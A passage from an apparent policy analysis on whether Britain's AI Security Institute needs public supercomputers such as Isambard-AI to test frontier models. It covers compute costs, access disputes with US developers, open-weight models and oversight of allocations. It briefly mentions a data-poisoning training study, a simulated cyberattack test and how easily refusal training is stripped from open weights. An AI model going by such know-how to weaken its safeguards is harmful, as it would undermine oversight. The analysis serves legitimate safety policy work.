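London Economics, which had a £265,224 contract to evaluate AIRR, found that capacity met early demand. That finding and Bristol's account of oversubscribed calls can both be true, because a call is oversubscribed when applicants request more hours than officials budgeted for it, even if the machine has spare capacity. The evaluation also covered AIRR's initial phase, before the newer allocations began to strain it.

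Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. In a survey, about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits of access outweighed the effort of getting it. I would treat the second result with some caution, because the survey covered people who had got time, and those whose applications failed might see the effort differently.

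The evaluation seems to have added little on safety. The contract included "Safer AI", but Salmon's summary contains no finding about it and no count of projects from government bodies.

The public machines are small compared with British demand for AI computing, which a separate study by the consultancy Technopolis put at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The study forecast demand of 1.1 trillion GPU-hours by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet around 15 per cent of current demand. That is hard to reconcile with the demand figure, because 15 per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The percentage probably reflects the survey behind it, in which users of national facilities were overrepresented. It may be a better guide for universities, which rely on those facilities for just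 under a third of their computing.

### Nvidia's pledge

The largest offer of computing for outside safety researchers comes from Nvidia, which on 14 October 2026 pledged $250 million of computing over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Most of it will go to the wider research community, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). A portion will go to three named recipients, which do not include AISI: BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford that works on AI systems that keep learning; SOFAIR, a laboratory led by University College London that works on open AI architectures; and Imperial College London, for safety engineering and robotics.

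Nvidia will provide $50 million a year in computer time, rather than cash, through British cloud companies that use its chips, according to Carrillo (2026), *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, which draws on the press release. The research will therefore run on commercial machines and should not add to the queue for Isambard-AI.

How much time this provides depends on the price per hour, which Nvidia has not published. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million would buy 25 million GPU-hours a year, about half of Isambard-AI's ceiling. At $5 it would buy 10 million, still more than the entire Open Access budget. All of this time is for safety and security, and no AIRR call has offered time solely for that purpose.

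Outside researchers do not yet know how to get any of Nvidia's compute. Nvidia had not chosen the cloud companies or settled the terms when it made the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Nvidia also gave no amounts for the three named recipients. AIRR's calls have published criteria and size limits, and a government team makes the final decision. Nvidia has not yet published anything comparable for the wider community's share. A company can also change its plans more easily than a government department can, although the government shelved £1.3 billion of public computing in 2024, which suggests the difference is not large.

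Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the research. The programme includes work with two of its own technologies for AI agents, OpenShell and Sentry, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). The work can still be useful, since researchers have to test safeguards on somebody's software. But the university group from the earlier example wants to train models from scratch to study what they learn from stories about AI, and that project may be no more central to Nvidia's programme than it was to the government's.

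## Does testing frontier models need public supercomputers?

Testers need little computing power of their own to test a closed model, because the developer keeps the model's weights (its parameters) and runs it on the developer's chips while testers send questions over the internet. Most of AISI's testing of new commercial models could therefore probably continue if Isambard-AI shut down. Other safety research needs many chips, either to run and alter models whose weights are public or to train new models. For that research, the question is whether the chips have to be publicly owned.

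### What each kind of work needs

| Work | Computing the tester supplies | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model | ordinary servers | the developer's permission, or a customer account once the model is on sale |
| Running or altering an open-weight model | from a few chips to a few hundred | a copy of the published weights |
| Training a model from scratch | around a hundred chips or more, for days or weeks | training data and code |

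One of AISI's cyber tests shows how cheap querying a frontier model can be. In "The Last Ones", an AI model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI averages ten attempts per model, so testing one model costs about $850. AISI doesn't need a supercomputer to avoid bills of this size, though it runs many other tests and newer models may cost more.

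An open-weight model has to fit in the memory of the tester's own or rented chips. Suppose it has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, as Isambard-AI's do:

1,000 GB ÷ 96 GB = 10.4, so at least 11 chips.

The model also needs working space, so 16 chips would be more comfortable. Running them for 30 days would use 11,520 GPU-hours, slightly more than the largest Gateway award. Retraining all the parameters takes far more memory, because the chips must also store corrections to each one. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, this would need 167 chips, almost exactly the number in Isambard-AI's first phase. Researchers often avoid this by training a small add-on and keeping the original weights unchanged.

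The access that researchers need also depends on what they are studying. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reviewed earlier research and interviewed AI researchers. It found that lack of access to relevant models often held research back, and that the type of access needed varied greatly between fields. To measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a researcher can ask it to try, but looking for signs of deception in its internal calculations requires seeing those calculations, which usually means having the weights.

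### Independence from the companies

Companies have an interest in how tests of their products turn out. When AISI tests a model on the developer's chips, the developer may be able to read the test questions and can withdraw access at any time. On a public machine, AISI could keep its questions private and repeat the tests for as long as it wanted.

AISI can run a closed model on Isambard-AI only if the developer hands over the weights, and no developer is publicly known to have done so. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government wrote that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and that it would ask companies for that access.

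Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with leading developers. But in 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to get some companies' models for testing before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to the newest American models, even though Isambard-AI had been complete for more than a year. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported early that month that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which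 it offered only to some American organisations. The request also appears to have covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. During that time, AISI could presumably have queried the models on general sale as an ordinary customer, but it could not have queried Mythos 5.1, and more chips in Bristol would not have changed that.

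Some early supporters of AIRR anticipated this problem. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues welcomed the plan for a national AI computer, partly because academics could use it to scrutinise frontier models. But they thought academics might do this more directly with access to the companies' existing models. They recommended that AIRR offer API access to frontier models (a way for researchers' software to query them) as well as computing time. AIRR's calls have offered only computing time.

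### How far open-weight models can stand in

AISI doesn't need a company's permission to study an open-weight model. Its researchers can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to see what a criminal could do with it. Some of the AISI Model Transparency team's work requires access to a model's weights. How much researchers can learn about closed models this way depends on how similar the two kinds are.

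In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and also ran the longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

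Other estimates are broadly similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the shortest estimate, putting the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general capability at the start of December.

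A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match them. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

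Open-weight models are therefore good for developing research methods, and the government also needs to know how dangerous the models themselves are. They are much less useful as an early warning about the newest closed models.

It is also unclear how much of this work needs a public supercomputer. Kimi K3's weights were not public when the two institutes published their results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so they presumably tested it through its developer's service or by special arrangement. For its own comparison, AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' services, but it did not say whose chips it used. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

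Isambard-AI may soon be more convenient for such tests. The University of Bristol is preparing a service that will run AI models for a wide range of users, who would no longer have to set up the models themselves.

### Training studies and the gap in scale

The data-poisoning study and the study of how AI is depicted both required control over each model's training data, so researchers could not have done them by querying a finished model. Training studies like these are the best technical reason for AISI to have a large supply of chips, because it can run them without any company's permission.

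A common rule is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the largest data-poisoning models, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, that gives:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion = 2 × 10²² operations.

At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would take about 14,000 hours. All 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, each running at that rate, would take less than three hours.

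The rate of 400 trillion operations a second per GPU is an assumption. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives a peak of more than 21 billion billion operations a second for the whole machine, and the assumed rate is about a tenth of each GPU's share of that. It is lower because the peak is for very low-precision arithmetic and chips spend part of any training run waiting for data. Tice and colleagues reported 20,000 GPU-hours for each of their runs, which implies about 320 trillion operations a second per GPU. At that speed, the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18,000 GPU-hours.

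Companies rarely disclose how much computing goes into their largest models. If one of them takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Isambard-AI would need about seven years to train it:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 400 trillion) = 229 million seconds, or 7.3 years.

The newest models may well need more computing, and would take proportionally longer to train. The government's planned twentyfold expansion of AIRR by 2030 would shorten this run to a little over four months, but only if the run used every chip in the service. By then the companies will presumably be training much larger models.

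AISI can therefore use Isambard-AI to study how training goes wrong in small models, but it could not realistically recreate a frontier model to study how its training went wrong. The assumed frontier run is about 25,000 times larger than the biggest run in the data-poisoning study.

Training studies don't strictly require public chips either. The main data-poisoning experiment may have run on Anthropic's computers. But a company can choose which questions to investigate, and may be reluctant to pay for a study that could embarrass it. The University of Bristol says training a large language model from scratch wasn't possible in Britain before Isambard-AI. That claim seems too strong for models of the size AISI has studied, since a hundred similar chips could train the 13-billion-parameter model in six days.

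### Keeping control in Britain

In June 2026 the US government abruptly cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, one speaker said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block access for everyone except US citizens. Others, including the minister, said Americans had lost access too. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

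McIntosh-Smith, the Bristol centre's director, sees the loss of foreign models as a reason for Britain to have its own AI computing. The argument is reasonable, though he has an obvious interest in it. But in June Britain lost access to models, not chips, and a British supercomputer cannot run a model whose weights are kept in America. Isambard-AI could run an open-weight substitute, but it would probably be Chinese and some months behind the American models.

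In the Lords exchange, Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued against relying on Chinese models. He proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British one, for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. Using all of Isambard-AI for three months would supply about 3 per cent of the operations in the assumed frontier run. That could produce a useful national model, but AISI would probably not learn much from it about the next Mythos.

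Renting chips from a British-owned cloud company could give AISI much the same protection. The US government would have no more direct control over that company's data centre than over the University of Bristol's. An American-owned data centre in Britain would offer less protection, because the US government could put pressure on its owner. Even Isambard-AI is not fully independent, since it relies on American suppliers for its chips and the rest of the system.

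At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, renting the equivalent of 1 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly ceiling would cost AISI just under $1 million, or around 1 per cent of its £66 million budget. Free public computing is a small convenience at that level of use. Renting 10 per cent would cost $9.5 million, which would make free access a substantial subsidy.

### Secret tests and closed weights

The British government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Alam and colleagues, who helped build Isambard-AI, wrote in 2024 that only OFFICIAL, the lowest level, applies to the machine, because it is a national research resource. That level covers most government work, so AISI can do plenty of research on Isambard-AI, but it should not run tests there that contain secret intelligence about, say, a weapons programme.

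The case for government testing is strongest for tests that involve secret material. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, since these require very sensitive knowledge. AISI would need a more secure computer than Isambard-AI or Dawn for any such test that uses secret material.

The classification does not by itself prevent AISI from holding a company's closed weights on Isambard-AI, because the weights are commercial property, not state secrets. The developer would have to judge whether the machine was secure enough. Alam and colleagues describe precautions including multi-factor authentication, expiring login certificates, a separate network for administrators and round-the-clock monitoring by the security company NCC Group. The operators can also cut off one user, or all of them, in an emergency.

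Thousands of people use Isambard-AI, and its designers could not readily separate them with virtual machines, the usual method, because jobs need direct access to the hardware for speed. A company with an unreleased model worth billions would probably want stronger separation, since it could never undo a theft of the weights. AISI may have a more secure place to keep such weights. The government's 2025 plan for a dedicated track called for computing in trusted environments, and part of Isambard-AI may have gained extra protection since Alam and colleagues described it.

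### More oversight for larger allocations

Public computers could also increase risk if people used them to build dangerous systems. Whittlestone and colleagues, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed tiered access to AIRR. Users who wanted larger amounts of computing power would have to show they would use it responsibly or submit their systems to outside review. The proposal built on earlier submissions to the government from both centres.

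AIRR has adopted at most part of this idea. The published rules do not appear to require outside review of the models users produce, beyond the peer review and the responsible-research criterion for Open Access.

Awards are still far too small to train a frontier model. The largest, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would provide about 2 × 10²⁴ operations at the assumed speed, or 0.4 per cent of the assumed frontier run. That is enough to train a model with roughly 130 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens.

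Altering an existing model is probably the greater danger. AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A small award might be enough, so a rule based only on GPU-hours would miss it. AIRR would do better to base oversight on what a project does as well as how much computing it uses.

### Staff, cloud or legal powers

Hardly anyone seems to be arguing publicly that the government should spend AIRR's money on AISI's staff or on commercial cloud instead. People who want to strengthen the institute have mostly focused on its legal position and its ability to keep good staff. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose, and linked the question to growing calls for regulation.

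In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) attributed AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and called on the government to protect and strengthen both. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September had also called for a statutory footing for AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe technical staff as the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

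Cutting AIRR to pay for more staff would be a poor trade for AISI if it uses only a small share of the machines. Most of the loss would fall on other users, and the government has already spent the money to build Isambard-AI. Moving part of the budget for future machines to staff would be more practical, especially if AISI has more ideas for experiments than people to run them.

A legal right to test models before release would cost much less than a supercomputer, and it would address the problem AISI had in September. But most of the companies it would apply to are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the White House then told an American company to withhold its model from AISI, the company would have to defy one government or delay its British launch.
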